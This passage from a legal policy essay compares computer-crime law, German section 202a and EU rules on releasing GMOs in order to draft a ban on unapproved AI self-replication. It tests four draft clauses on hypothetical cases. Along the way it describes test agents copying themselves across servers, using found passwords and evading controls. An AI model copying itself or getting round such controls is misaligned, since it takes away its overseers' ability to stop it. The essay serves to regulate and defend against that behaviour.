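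A lawyer could see the problem with the words "without authorization" before most of the leading appeals. In *Cybercrime's Scope*, Kerr (2003) imagined a student researching the Ku Klux Klan. Her internet provider's terms forbid her to transmit hateful material. She enters a Klan website by clicking to say that she is a white supremacist, which the site requires of all visitors. She guesses a password to enter a university's site, then emails what she found to a friend who has told her to stop sending such things. Kerr asked which of the four computers the student had used without authorization, and pointed out that the statutes didn't say who sets the limits or how.

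Courts later faced real versions of Kerr's puzzle, over MySpace's terms in *Drew* and Facebook's letter in *Power Ventures*. Kerr was partly describing existing rulings, but the later cases still suggest that the disputes came more from the wording of the statutes than from bad luck. A self-copying agent can easily involve as many sources of permission as the student in the puzzle did: its user, its developer, the model's licence and the company that rents out the server.

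### What an owner can permit

The most serious objection is that the two kinds of rule protect different people. Access laws protect whoever is in charge of a computer, so there is no crime if that person agrees to let someone in. A ban on self-replication is meant to protect everyone else, so that person's agreement may not reduce the danger.

WILLING OWNER shows the difference. The man who approves unlimited copying on his own machines has wronged nobody under the CFAA or the CMA. Yet the World Economic Forum piece objects to self-replication because it "undermines human control" and can amplify harm if systems evade shutdown. The man's consent solves neither problem and may make them worse, since the person best placed to stop the copies wants them to continue. Similarly, a homeowner can invite anyone she likes to dinner, but she can't give herself permission to keep dynamite in the cellar,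 because it would endanger the neighbours too.

Treating unauthorized access like trespass also lets an owner refuse access for any reason. Wu criticizes the resulting "platform-veto rule", under which a website could expose an AI company to federal liability by objecting to its agent. Such a rule would be an odd way to control a public danger, since an owner might forbid harmless copies made by a competitor's agent and allow dangerous ones made by his own.

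The reply is that disputes over permission come from making an act depend on permission, whatever the rule protects. If a law forbids dynamite without permission, people can still argue about who may permit it, how much they permitted and whether a condition in the small print counts. The comparison therefore still predicts similar disputes over a ban on unapproved AI self-replication.

But drafters can't learn about WILLING OWNER from the history of access law, where an owner's full consent is never a failure. If they had studied only the CFAA and the CMA, they might define approval clearly but let the wrong person give it.

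### Permission to release organisms that reproduce

The law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), whose genes people have altered in ways that natural breeding doesn't, may be a better model for who gives permission. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) controls their release into the environment. It defines an organism as "any biological entity capable of replication or of transferring genetic material". The preamble explains that living organisms may reproduce and cross national frontiers, and that the effects "may be irreversible". One could argue for controlling AI replication in almost the same words.

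Before releasing a GMO, a person must apply to a public authority in the country concerned. The application includes a risk assessment and plans for monitoring the organism and responding to emergencies. Under the European Union procedure, the authority has 90 days to reply, not counting time spent waiting for further information. The applicant may go ahead only after receiving written consent, and must follow any conditions in it.

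A farmer can't approve the release of a GMO just because he owns the field. The authority should consent only once it is satisfied that the release will be safe for people and the environment. If somebody releases a GMO without authorization, the government must make sure the release stops, start remedial work if necessary and tell the public. A country can also provisionally restrict an approved product if it turns out to be a risk, according to a summary by the UN Environment Programme.

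Under rules like these, the man in WILLING OWNER would have to persuade an authority that his copies were safe. His ownership of the machines would show where the copies would run, but it would not entitle him to run them.

The directive also avoids the problem of what to count, which arose in the discussion of LOAD, where one setting starts 400 copies. Consent covers a release, so nobody has to apply again each time a plant sets seed. An authority can accept a single application for releases of the same organism on several sites if they have the same purpose and happen within a defined period. The equivalent for AI would be one application covering a model, a group of machines, a purpose and an end date. Access law never settled what to count. Kerr notes that Robert Morris's appeal left open whether he committed one act of access when he released his worm or a new one each time it replicated.

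The comparison with GMOs has its own weaknesses. An AI system might look for passwords that let it copy itself to other computers, and maize does nothing comparable. Releasing a crop into a field is also a fairly distinct event, whereas an AI company starts copies all day. And the directive's definition of release covers only organisms without specific containment measures, so the owner of a data centre could argue that his copies are more like plants in a sealed greenhouse. A regulator would have to decide whether a data centre connected to the internet counts as contained.

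Having a public authority did not end legal disputes either. The directive exempts organisms made with certain older techniques that have a long safety record. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice considered how the directive applied to plants produced by mutagenesis, which changes an organism's own genes without adding foreign ones, and ruled that plants made with the newer gene-editing methods were not exempt. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes the reaction of a Professor Jansson, whose gene-edited cabbage was the same plant before and after the ruling: "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO."

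In that case the argument was over whether the cabbage needed consent, and nobody had to ask whether an authority had given it. An AI regulator should expect a similar argument over whether a smaller, slightly weaker model counts as a copy. Giving the decision to an authority makes it clearer whether permission was granted, but it also gives people a reason to dispute what needs a permit.

The European dispute also ended differently. The court's ruling brought more plants under the GMO rules, and politicians later exempted some of them. In June, the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announced a split into two categories, the second of which stays under the GMO rules. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* explains that plants in the first category, whose changes could have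 arisen through conventional breeding, will count as ordinary plants once someone verifies that they qualify.

American courts read the CFAA's broad wording narrowly, while Congress left that wording unchanged. They probably did so partly because of the rule of lenity, which resolves ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. The EU directive requires governments to take account of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a danger is no reason to delay preventing it. Courts therefore won't necessarily read a clause narrowly just because it requires permission.

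### Which cases reach court

The claim that permission became the main dispute relies on court cases, which are an unrepresentative sample. Almost every login is plainly authorized, and nobody sues over it. Many plainly unauthorized logins never reach an appeal either, because the hacker pleads guilty or is never caught. That leaves the appeal courts with a small group of cases in which permission was arguable. A rule could work well nearly all the time and still produce a court record made up mostly of borderline cases.

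Private lawsuits add to the distortion. In 1994, Congress let victims sue under the CFAA, but few did at first. Between 2002 and 2012, the number of trial court opinions in such suits grew more than tenfold, according to Mayer's 2016 study, *Cybercrime Litigation*. Mayer collected 325 civil filings from 2012, along with criminal charges against 133 defendants, and sorted them by who accused whom of what.

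| Share of 2012 CFAA cases | Civil filings | Criminal defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arose from a business or employment relationship | 73% | 57% |
| Accused was a stranger or unidentified | 12% | 33% |
| Accused had got past a technical protection | 30% | 51% |
| Accused had misappropriated information | 52% | 62% |

About half of the civil filings made no other claim under federal law, which suggests that many companies used the CFAA to get an ordinary dispute into federal court. In one case, Dyanne Deuel, who managed medical technicians for a chain of surgical clinics, brought a whistleblower suit alleging that doctors had covered up malpractice. Her employers responded by suing her under the CFAA for looking at the patient's electronic chart. If companies could sue over unapproved copies of AI systems, one could likewise sue an engineer who had started an extra copy to document a fault.

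Mayer recommends abolishing private lawsuits under the CFAA. None of the approval clauses creates a right to sue, so a legislature could avoid such lawsuits by not adding one. If it did add one, lawsuits would probably follow, since they have continued under the CFAA even after *Van Buren*. In January 2026 a federal appeals court partly revived a case between two pest control companies, one of which accuses the other's employees of bribery. IP Update's *Case exterminated too soon* (2026) reports that the CFAA claim survives.

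The criminal cases suggest that a ban on private lawsuits would help only partly. More than half of the defendants had a business or employment connection with the victim, and about half had not bypassed any technical protection. Of the 38 defendants whose charges concerned government computers, 21 had misused valid logins, and 12 of those 21 worked in law enforcement. Nathan Van Buren's case, which reached the Supreme Court nine years later, was therefore fairly typical.

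*John*, *Rodriguez*, *Nosal*, *Drew* and *Van Buren* were all prosecutions. Mayer also found that criminal cases surged about ten years before civil ones, and suggests that prosecutors pursued broad readings first and companies followed. The main exception is the loyalty reading, since *Citrin* was an employer's lawsuit. Without private suits, American law might not have had the loyalty reading, but the dispute between barriers and rules would still have arisen.

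These figures come from a single year and from cases that Mayer found by keyword search. Some civil cases appear more than once because Mayer counted each filing. Mayer is also a self-described critic of the statute and took part in the Swartz litigation. But the counts cover cases as filed, before judges and settlements had selected the arguable ones, and permission was still central to many of them. In the 70% of civil filings without a technical break-in, the plaintiff presumably had to rely on some other limit on what the defendant was allowed to do.

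Counting lawsuits cannot show how often people obeyed the law without trouble. This matters less than it might seem for an approval clause, because existing law already covers the clearest cases, such as a worm on a stranger's server. Much of what a new clause would add therefore concerns cases where someone can claim to have had permission.

### A rule for a few large developers

A legislature might also remove the causes of the dispute by passing a licensing law for a few large developers, with defined terms and a regulator, instead of creating a crime that anyone can commit. The IDAIS Beijing statement recommends something close to this, calling for governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. A dozen companies with legal departments need less protection from vague wording than a teenager who has joined MySpace, because they can ask the regulator whether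 a setting needs approval before they switch it on.

This objection is partly right, as a comparison of the four causes shows.

| Cause of the disputes | Approval clauses as written | Licences for a few large developers |
|---|---|---|
| An undefined term | Present | Smaller, but "copy" and "system" still need boundaries |
| Several people who might give permission | Present | Gone, if only the regulator can approve |
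| Private rules that might limit permission | Present, in model licences and cloud contracts | Mostly gone |
| An act that people perform every day | Present | Still present |

Statutory definitions help less than drafters tend to hope. The computer crime laws of Kansas and Washington had essentially identical definitions of "access", both of which included the word "approach". Kerr describes how each state prosecuted a man who had repeatedly dialled a telephone company's computer. The Washington court applied the definition and held that guessing access codes was access. The Kansas court thought the definition would be unconstitutionally vague if taken literally, because merely standing near a computer might be a crime. It used a dictionary definition instead, and found no access because nobody had proved that the defendant got past the password prompt.

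The same question could come up for copying. An agent might send a model's weights to a second server, where the program then fails to start. By Palisade's measure the agent hasn't copied itself, but a regulator worried about theft would probably say that it has.

Large developers start more copies than anyone else, so almost everything a licence regulates will be ordinary business. The World Economic Forum piece says a good red line should prohibit something clearly defined and obviously unacceptable. It is doubtful that self-replication meets either condition until someone has distinguished it from the scaling that keeps a website running.

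The larger weakness is in whom the law covers. A model can run on a handful of cheap TV boxes, whose owners are not large developers. A law that leaves these owners out will be clearer but will miss much of the danger. If it includes them, the legislature is again writing rules for the general public, and judges will have the same reasons to worry about fair warning.

Licensing would also let the regulator respond to a dispute within months by publishing guidance or amending a licence. Under the CFAA, judges had to clarify the law, and even helpful rulings caused confusion. By the time Mayer wrote *The “Narrow” Interpretation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, three appeals courts had adopted the narrow reading, which he described as perplexing to both scholars and practitioners.

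### Thirty-five years and ninety days

The Supreme Court took 35 years to interpret the CFAA's language on authorization. The delay was less serious than it sounds, because only people in arguable positions had to wait. Lower courts could decide the plain cases, as they did with Morris's within three years.

Even a quick court may be too slow to deal with copying. Amazon won its injunction against Perplexity after four months and lost it five months later, with the question of whose permission counted still undecided. A commercial dispute can tolerate a nine-month delay, but Palisade's chain of copies took less than three hours, and even the slow replicator that Zhou and Freeman describe would double in days. If it started as a single copy and doubled every five days, it would double 18 times in 90 days and reach 262,144 copies, if it could find enough machines.

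A European authority has ninety days to answer an application to release a GMO, and the organism can't be released in the meantime. Requiring permission in advance puts the burden of delay on the applicant, while punishing people afterwards puts it on everyone the copies might harm.

Computer access laws mostly apply after the fact, which is usually tolerable for unauthorized access. If a court takes five years to decide that a clerk shouldn't have opened a file, the delay doesn't itself cause thousands more files to be opened. Copies that make copies, however, get harder to deal with during a dispute because they can keep multiplying. A software copy is easier to destroy than a seed once someone knows where it is, but finding every copy could be very hard.

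Requiring permission in advance causes delays. The EU took eight years to replace the rules that applied to Jansson's cabbage, and the new ones won't apply until mid-2028. A cloud service that had to give 90 days' notice before adding copies would be useless on a busy evening. Advance approval is practical only if it covers a whole service, as consent to a release covers a whole crop. Someone also has to prevent copying outside the approval, since an approval requirement won't stop an agent by itself.

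### A duty to build systems that need approval

The Beijing clause uses the word "able", so it restricts what a system can do and works as a design requirement. That makes it closer to the rules for aircraft than to the CFAA, which doesn't forbid owning a computer that could break into another.

To comply, a developer would have to make copying depend on something that only a human can supply. For example, the software that starts new copies could require a digital key stored where the agent can't reach it. Testers would then try to get the agent to copy itself without the key. IDAIS puts the burden on the developer to show convincingly that its systems won't cross the line, through rigorous tests, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". The World Economic Forum piece suggests a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular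 environment. It also recommends built-in safeguards in case that argument is wrong.

Such a duty would avoid much of the American dispute. If the approver allowed 20 copies and the agent could make a twenty-first, the developer would be in breach for not making the software enforce the limit, and nobody would need to decide whether a written limit counts as a gate. An investigator could also find the breach before anyone was harmed, which largely solves the problem of time.

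Disputes about what "able" means would take its place. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 replicated in about one in seven of Palisade's runs. Whether that makes it able to replicate may depend on how many attempts the testers allow. A model's developer could also say that the ability belongs to whoever built the harness. Tests can prove that a system is able to copy itself but not that it is unable to, because a failed test shows only that it didn't do so that time.

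Some of the comparison with access law remains, because the lock has to open for somebody. A drafter must still say whose key opens it, how many copies each use of the key allows and when the approval expires. *Allison*, *Power Ventures* and the objection about owners are all relevant to these questions. If the man in WILLING OWNER holds the key to his own machines, even a perfectly designed system lets him use it as often as he likes. A design duty protects the public only from copying that nobody approved, so a public authority is needed to protect them from copying approved by the wrong person.

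It also comes too late for models that people have already downloaded, such as the Qwen model in Palisade's tests, because developers can't add a lock to copies on other people's disks. The law can only set rules for the people who run those copies, and such rules have all four features that made "without authorization" so hard to apply.

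## Four ways to word an approval clause, tried on the same cases

A legislature that wants to regulate the people who run AI copies has to state what permission they need. The four clauses below all begin "No person may copy an AI system, or run an AI system that copies itself," but end differently.

- Clause A: "without authorization."
- Clause B: "without consent, to copying of that kind, from a person entitled to control copying of the system and from a person responsible for each machine that receives a copy."
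- Clause C: "by bypassing a technical control designed to prevent the access or the copying."
- Clause D: "without a permit from the public authority."

Clause A uses the CFAA's phrase without defining any terms. Clause B follows the CMA and requires two consents because one person may control the weights while another is responsible for the machine. Clause C is the barrier reading, which is explicit in German law and in a failed American bill. Clause D works like the European rules on releasing GMOs.

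All four clauses put the duty on a person, so that a court has somebody to punish. The table does not account for what that person knew. WITHDRAWN APPROVAL assumes that the person withdrawing approval is the one whose approval the clause required, and that the operator has heard about the withdrawal. The other cases assume that nobody has a permit.

| Case | A: "without authorization" | B: consent | C: technical control | D: permit |
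|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAD | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| PRIVATE USE | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Forbidden |
| FOUND PASSWORD | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| OVERNIGHT TASK | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Forbidden |
| WITHDRAWN APPROVAL | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| WILLING OWNER | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| LABORATORY TEST | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden |

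The clauses agree only on FOUND PASSWORD, which hacking laws largely cover already.

### Undefined authorization and careless owners

Clause A leaves three cases to the courts. In PRIVATE USE, judges would again have to choose between the barrier reading and the rule reading. In OVERNIGHT TASK, they would have to decide whether a deadline implies permission to copy.

WILLING OWNER is hard to decide under clause A, which doesn't specify whose authorization counts. A judge who followed the access laws would treat the owner's permission as authorization, but one who thought the legislature meant to protect the public might conclude that only an official can authorize unlimited copying. In a criminal case, the rule of lenity would favour the owner.

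Clause B gives a clear but wrong result in WILLING OWNER. The owner controls the machines and has agreed, so if the model's licence allows copying, he can make as many copies as he likes. Even a well-meaning manager who approves "all copying needed for the project" without reading the request has given the same consent.

PRIVATE USE stays unclear under clause B because "copying of that kind" may or may not include the purpose of the copying, though *Allison* favours the employer. The result in OVERNIGHT TASK depends on what the user would have said if the agent had asked him, as in *Lennon*.

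Clause B also inherits a weakness from the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, under which consent may come from "any person who is so entitled". If two directors have equal authority over a server and one withdraws consent, the copying could continue with the other's consent, so withdrawal works reliably only if a single person is in charge. An agent that one director refused could also ask the other.

### Section 202a and Aaron's Law

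Germany requires a barrier by statute. Section 202a of the German Criminal Code, in the Council of Europe's translation, punishes anyone who overcomes a safeguard to unlawfully obtain data meant for someone else, provided the data were "especially protected against unauthorised access". The maximum sentence is three years. The offence concerns access to data rather than to a computer, according to the Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention*, so it suits the theft of a model's weights.

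After Aaron Swartz's death, US Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden tried to amend the CFAA to require that the accused had bypassed a barrier. "Vagueness is the core flaw of the CFAA," they wrote in an article quoted by Reason (2013). A later version of their bill, the US Senate's *Aaron's Law Act of 2015* (2015), would have deleted "exceeds authorized access" and defined "access without authorization" as obtaining information on a computer, without authorization to obtain it, by knowingly circumventing a "technological or physical" measure designed to keep unauthorized people out. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Aaron's Law Act of 2015* (2015).

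Under that definition, a court would still have to decide what authorization is, but only when someone had got past a barrier. The German offence similarly applies only to someone who acts "unlawfully". EFF (2013) had proposed combining the two conditions more simply, as circumventing a technological barrier without the owner's "express or implied permission".

Clause C doesn't mention permission, which causes a problem in LABORATORY TEST. Palisade's agents broke through the defences of a server that the researchers had set up for that purpose. Read literally, clause C might forbid the experiment, although everyone concerned had agreed to it. Adding EFF's condition would solve this.

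Courts also have to decide how strong a barrier must be. According to the headnote of a 2020 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, *5 StR 614/19*), data are specially secured if precautions prevent access or make it appreciably harder.

In practice a weak precaution can be enough, as Scherschel reports in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case*. Modern Solution, a software company, kept the details of about 700,000 online shoppers in one database. Every customer had the same password, which was stored unencrypted in a program that anyone could download. In 2021 an IT consultant examining the software for one of those customers found the password, opened the database and publicized the flaw through a blogger.

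A local court first rejected the charges because the data had not been effectively protected. A higher court disagreed, and in January 2024 the local court convicted the consultant and fined him. He lost his appeals, and the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear his complaint.

An agent that finds a working password in a file is in much the same position, so clause C probably forbids FOUND PASSWORD. A published password might lead to a different result, because the appeal court relied on the password in its case being neither easy to guess nor publicly known. The American sponsors also took a broad view of circumvention. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Section-by-Section Summary of Aaron's Law* counts both tricking someone into giving access and using a login that an authorized person has shared as circumvention.

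Section 202a makes no exception for good motives. In *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a paper for the German Informatics Society, Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) argue that fear of prosecution makes volunteers report flaws through a government agency or a hackers' association instead of directly to the company. Germany's governing parties have promised legal certainty for security researchers, but the society was still calling for reform in August 2026.

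Clause C's main weakness is that it permits copying wherever nobody has installed a control. In Anthropic's simulated network, the target machines required no password, so a worm that spread the same way through real homes would comply with clause C. In WITHDRAWN APPROVAL, the copies could keep copying themselves until somebody closed the account they were using.

A German case about illegally obtained bitcoins suggests how much a barrier test can miss. In *1 StR 412/16* (2017), the BGH recorded 327,379 counts of altering data but only 245,534 of obtaining data under section 202a. Altering data is an offence whether or not there was a barrier. The other 81,845 counts presumably concern computers on which the prosecution couldn't prove that the defendant had overcome one. If each count had been an AI copy, clause C would have missed a quarter of them.

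The sponsors of Aaron's Law addressed this problem for viruses by leaving section 1030(a)(5)(A) unchanged. That provision covers malicious code that causes damage, even if the code passes no barrier. An approval clause modelled on their bill would need a similar provision that also covers copies that do no damage.

### Permits and thresholds

The column for clause D has no "unclear" because anyone can check whether a permit exists. People could still argue about what a particular permit covers. The larger problem is that clause D prohibits ordinary business, including LOAD, until an authority has approved it.

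A threshold would have to exempt routine copying while still covering dangerous copying. IDAIS recommends registration thresholds based on computing power or capability. A computing threshold would work poorly for a ban on replication because it would miss the small models that have already copied themselves in tests.

Counting copies would be better. An operator might need a permit only if an approval allows more than 500 copies at once, or if no software outside the agent's control enforces the maximum. LOAD would then need no permit if the scaling software capped copies at 500 or fewer. WILLING OWNER would need one because the owner set no maximum. A provider running tens of thousands of copies could get a single permit for the whole service.

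The figure of 500 is arbitrary, and a regulator would need evidence to choose a better one. An operator could also split copies among several companies to stay below the threshold, so the count would have to include all copies under common control.

### "Without right" in international law

Countries negotiating a common ban on replication would probably look at existing cybercrime treaties, which use the phrase "without right" to describe a lack of permission. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to criminalize intentional access to a computer system "without right", but does not define the phrase.

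According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the phrase takes its meaning from context and can refer to conduct without "legislative, executive, administrative, judicial, contractual or consensual" authority. National law decides exactly what "intentionally" means. The report offers guidance and is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

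A country could use any of the four clauses and still fit that description. It could copy the undefined phrase into its own law (A), rely on the owner's consent (B) or require administrative authority in the form of a permit (D). It could also choose C, because the convention lets countries limit the access offence to people who infringe security measures.

According to the explanatory report, access is lawful if the owner has authorized it, for example to test the system, and anyone who maintains a public website implicitly consents to visitors. Sending a file to a computer does not count as access under the report. An agent that uploaded its weights to a server that accepts files from anyone would therefore not have accessed that server, although starting the copy there might count as access.

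*Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) defines conduct as "without right" if the owner or another right holder has not authorized it, or if national law does not permit it. EU countries must punish intentional access without right when it infringes a security measure, except in minor cases. Under the preamble, breaking terms of service or using an employer's system for private purposes should not be the sole basis for a prosecution, and people should not be liable if they did not know their access was unauthorized.

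The directive's access offence therefore combines the owner's consent from clause B with the barrier from clause C. For replication, the words about national law matter more. One country could require a permit for copying and treat WILLING OWNER's copies as made "without right" despite his consent, but another country would not have to.

The UN convention on cybercrime again leaves "without right" undefined, although the text in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) defines 15 other terms, including "electronic data" and "emergency". It also lets countries require that the offence involve infringing a security measure. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries have signed the convention but only three have ratified it, of the 40 needed. The United States has not signed it.

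If a new treaty banned "the replication of an AI system without right", each country would still decide who may approve copying, whether the owner's consent is enough and whether the copying must bypass a control. Differences between countries on these points matter less for hacking, because the owner of a hacked computer objects in every country. They matter more in WILLING OWNER, where the owner agrees and the people at risk may live abroad.

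He could move his machines to a country that had adopted clause B. A country with clause D might then be unable to have him extradited, because extradition can depend, as in Bellencs's case, on whether the conduct is a crime in both countries. One reason the Council of Europe gave for harmonising the law was to prevent such moves to countries with lower standards.

IDAIS wants to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. A ban on replication "without right" would give an auditor little to measure if every country could define that term for itself. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for red lines that are "clear and verifiable", and such a ban would meet neither requirement.

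Governments are already discussing AI offences. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe proposals for a treaty to supplement the UN convention. China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI, and Russia's much broader draft covers the criminal use of AI. The EU, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain wants governments to show first that neither the convention nor other international frameworks already cover the conduct.

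A general ban on replication would only partly pass the British test. The UN convention's offences of illegal access and interference with data already cover most copies that break into other people's computers. They don't cover copies on a willing owner's machines, so a protocol could focus on those if it specified who must approve them.

### A fuller clause

A better clause would require clause B's consent for ordinary copying and also clause D's permit above a threshold. The operator would have to provide clause C's barrier as a safeguard, but the barrier would no longer determine whether copying is lawful. The table lists each element with the dispute it is meant to address.

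| Element | Proposed rule | Dispute it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A named person with authority over the weights and the person responsible for each machine. The public authority must also approve more than 500 copies, or any copying without an enforced maximum. | Whether an intern can reverse a manager's refusal (*Nosal II*); WILLING OWNER |
| Which system | An approval covers one identified set of weights. The ban covers any model, or part of one, that an agent installs to continue its work. | Whether an agent running on Claude copies "itself" by installing Qwen |
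| How many copies | A maximum number running at once, including copies made by other copies. | LOAD; the number of emails in *Lennon* |
| Whose machines | Only machines that the approval lists or describes. | *Morris*; FOUND PASSWORD |
| What purpose | Copies made for any purpose not stated in the approval are unapproved. | PRIVATE USE; the false reason code in *Bignell* |
| Until when | The approval lapses on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. | Copies that go on running after everyone has forgotten them |
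| How approval ends early | Any required approver can withdraw by written notice to the operator, who must block new copies at once and take reasonable steps to shut down the others. | *Power Ventures*; WITHDRAWN APPROVAL |
| What silence means | No approval. A deadline or a default setting is not enough. | OVERNIGHT TASK |
| Who is liable | Whoever runs the agent or controls its permissions, but not the owner of a machine that a copy entered without consent. | *Amazon v. Perplexity*; the Finnish server in Palisade's chain |
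| Mental element | The crime requires knowledge of unapproved copying or recklessness about it. An operator who fails to monitor an agent faces a fine unless he took all reasonable precautions. | Copies that nobody knew about |

Under the rule on systems, no one has to decide whether two models have "similar" abilities. An approval could identify the weights by a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes whenever the file does. Every new version would need its own approval, which is inconvenient, though one document could list several versions.

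The ban has to cover parts of a model because a model can run across several machines without any of them holding a complete copy, as Anthropic's researchers showed with 15 TV boxes. Section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* offers a precedent, since its references to a program include part of a program. The section also counts outputting a program as access, even if the output is in a form that no computer could run. A similar rule would cover weights that reach a second server even if the model then fails to start.

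Purpose is the riskiest element to enforce with criminal penalties. If private use alone made copying a crime, the engineer in PRIVATE USE could go to prison for something most employers would treat as a disciplinary matter. The European Union directive's approach to private use at work is a sensible model. Someone who breached only the purpose limit could be fined or dismissed, and the criminal offence could apply to copying beyond the approved number, machines or date.

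Wherever possible, software outside the agent's control should enforce those three limits. Having the limits in code as well as in writing would largely avoid the question the US Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren*, whether a written limit can count as a gate. If the software failed, the written limits would still apply.

In OVERNIGHT TASK, the user would have to approve a maximum number of copies before going to bed. This need not take long, because the agent's settings could have fields for the number, the machines and an end time. The user should have to fill these in himself. A box the provider had already ticked would repeat the problem in *Drew*, where MySpace users agreed to terms they had probably never read.

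Under the fuller clause, LOAD is lawful if someone has set a cap of 500 or fewer and the approval is still in force. PRIVATE USE is a breach but not a crime. FOUND PASSWORD is forbidden. In WITHDRAWN APPROVAL, any copying after the operator has received notice is also forbidden. The man in WILLING OWNER needs a permit. In LABORATORY TEST, the researchers' written plan can serve as the approval because it sets the same limits.

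### Disputes that remain

People will argue over the words "to continue its work." An agent might install a small model to sort its user's photographs, which seems harmless, or install one to take over its job if somebody shuts it down. Many cases will fall between these, and how to classify them may depend on instructions recorded only in the agent's logs.

The clause also has little effect on agents that create helpers without installing anything. An agent built on Claude or GPT can ask the developer's service to start a hundred more sessions, which puts a hundred more agents to work without moving any weights. The developer may not need to start another copy of the model. A ban that included these sessions would cover much ordinary use, but one that left them out would let an operator build a large group of agents without approval.

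Users and providers will dispute liability when both control an agent's permissions. A court could hold each party responsible for the copying that party could reasonably have prevented, but they would disagree about what was reasonable. Judges would also have to decide when an operator is reckless to run a model after tests show that it sometimes copies itself.

A longer clause also gives people more words to argue about. Courts in Kansas and Washington reached different results with almost the same definition of "access", and the fuller clause has ten elements. A regulator could publish examples and update them, but this would help large companies more than someone renting servers for a night.

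Better wording would do little to stop an operator who ignores the clause and runs a downloaded model on his own machines. He would clearly be breaking the law, but the authorities would still have to find the copies.
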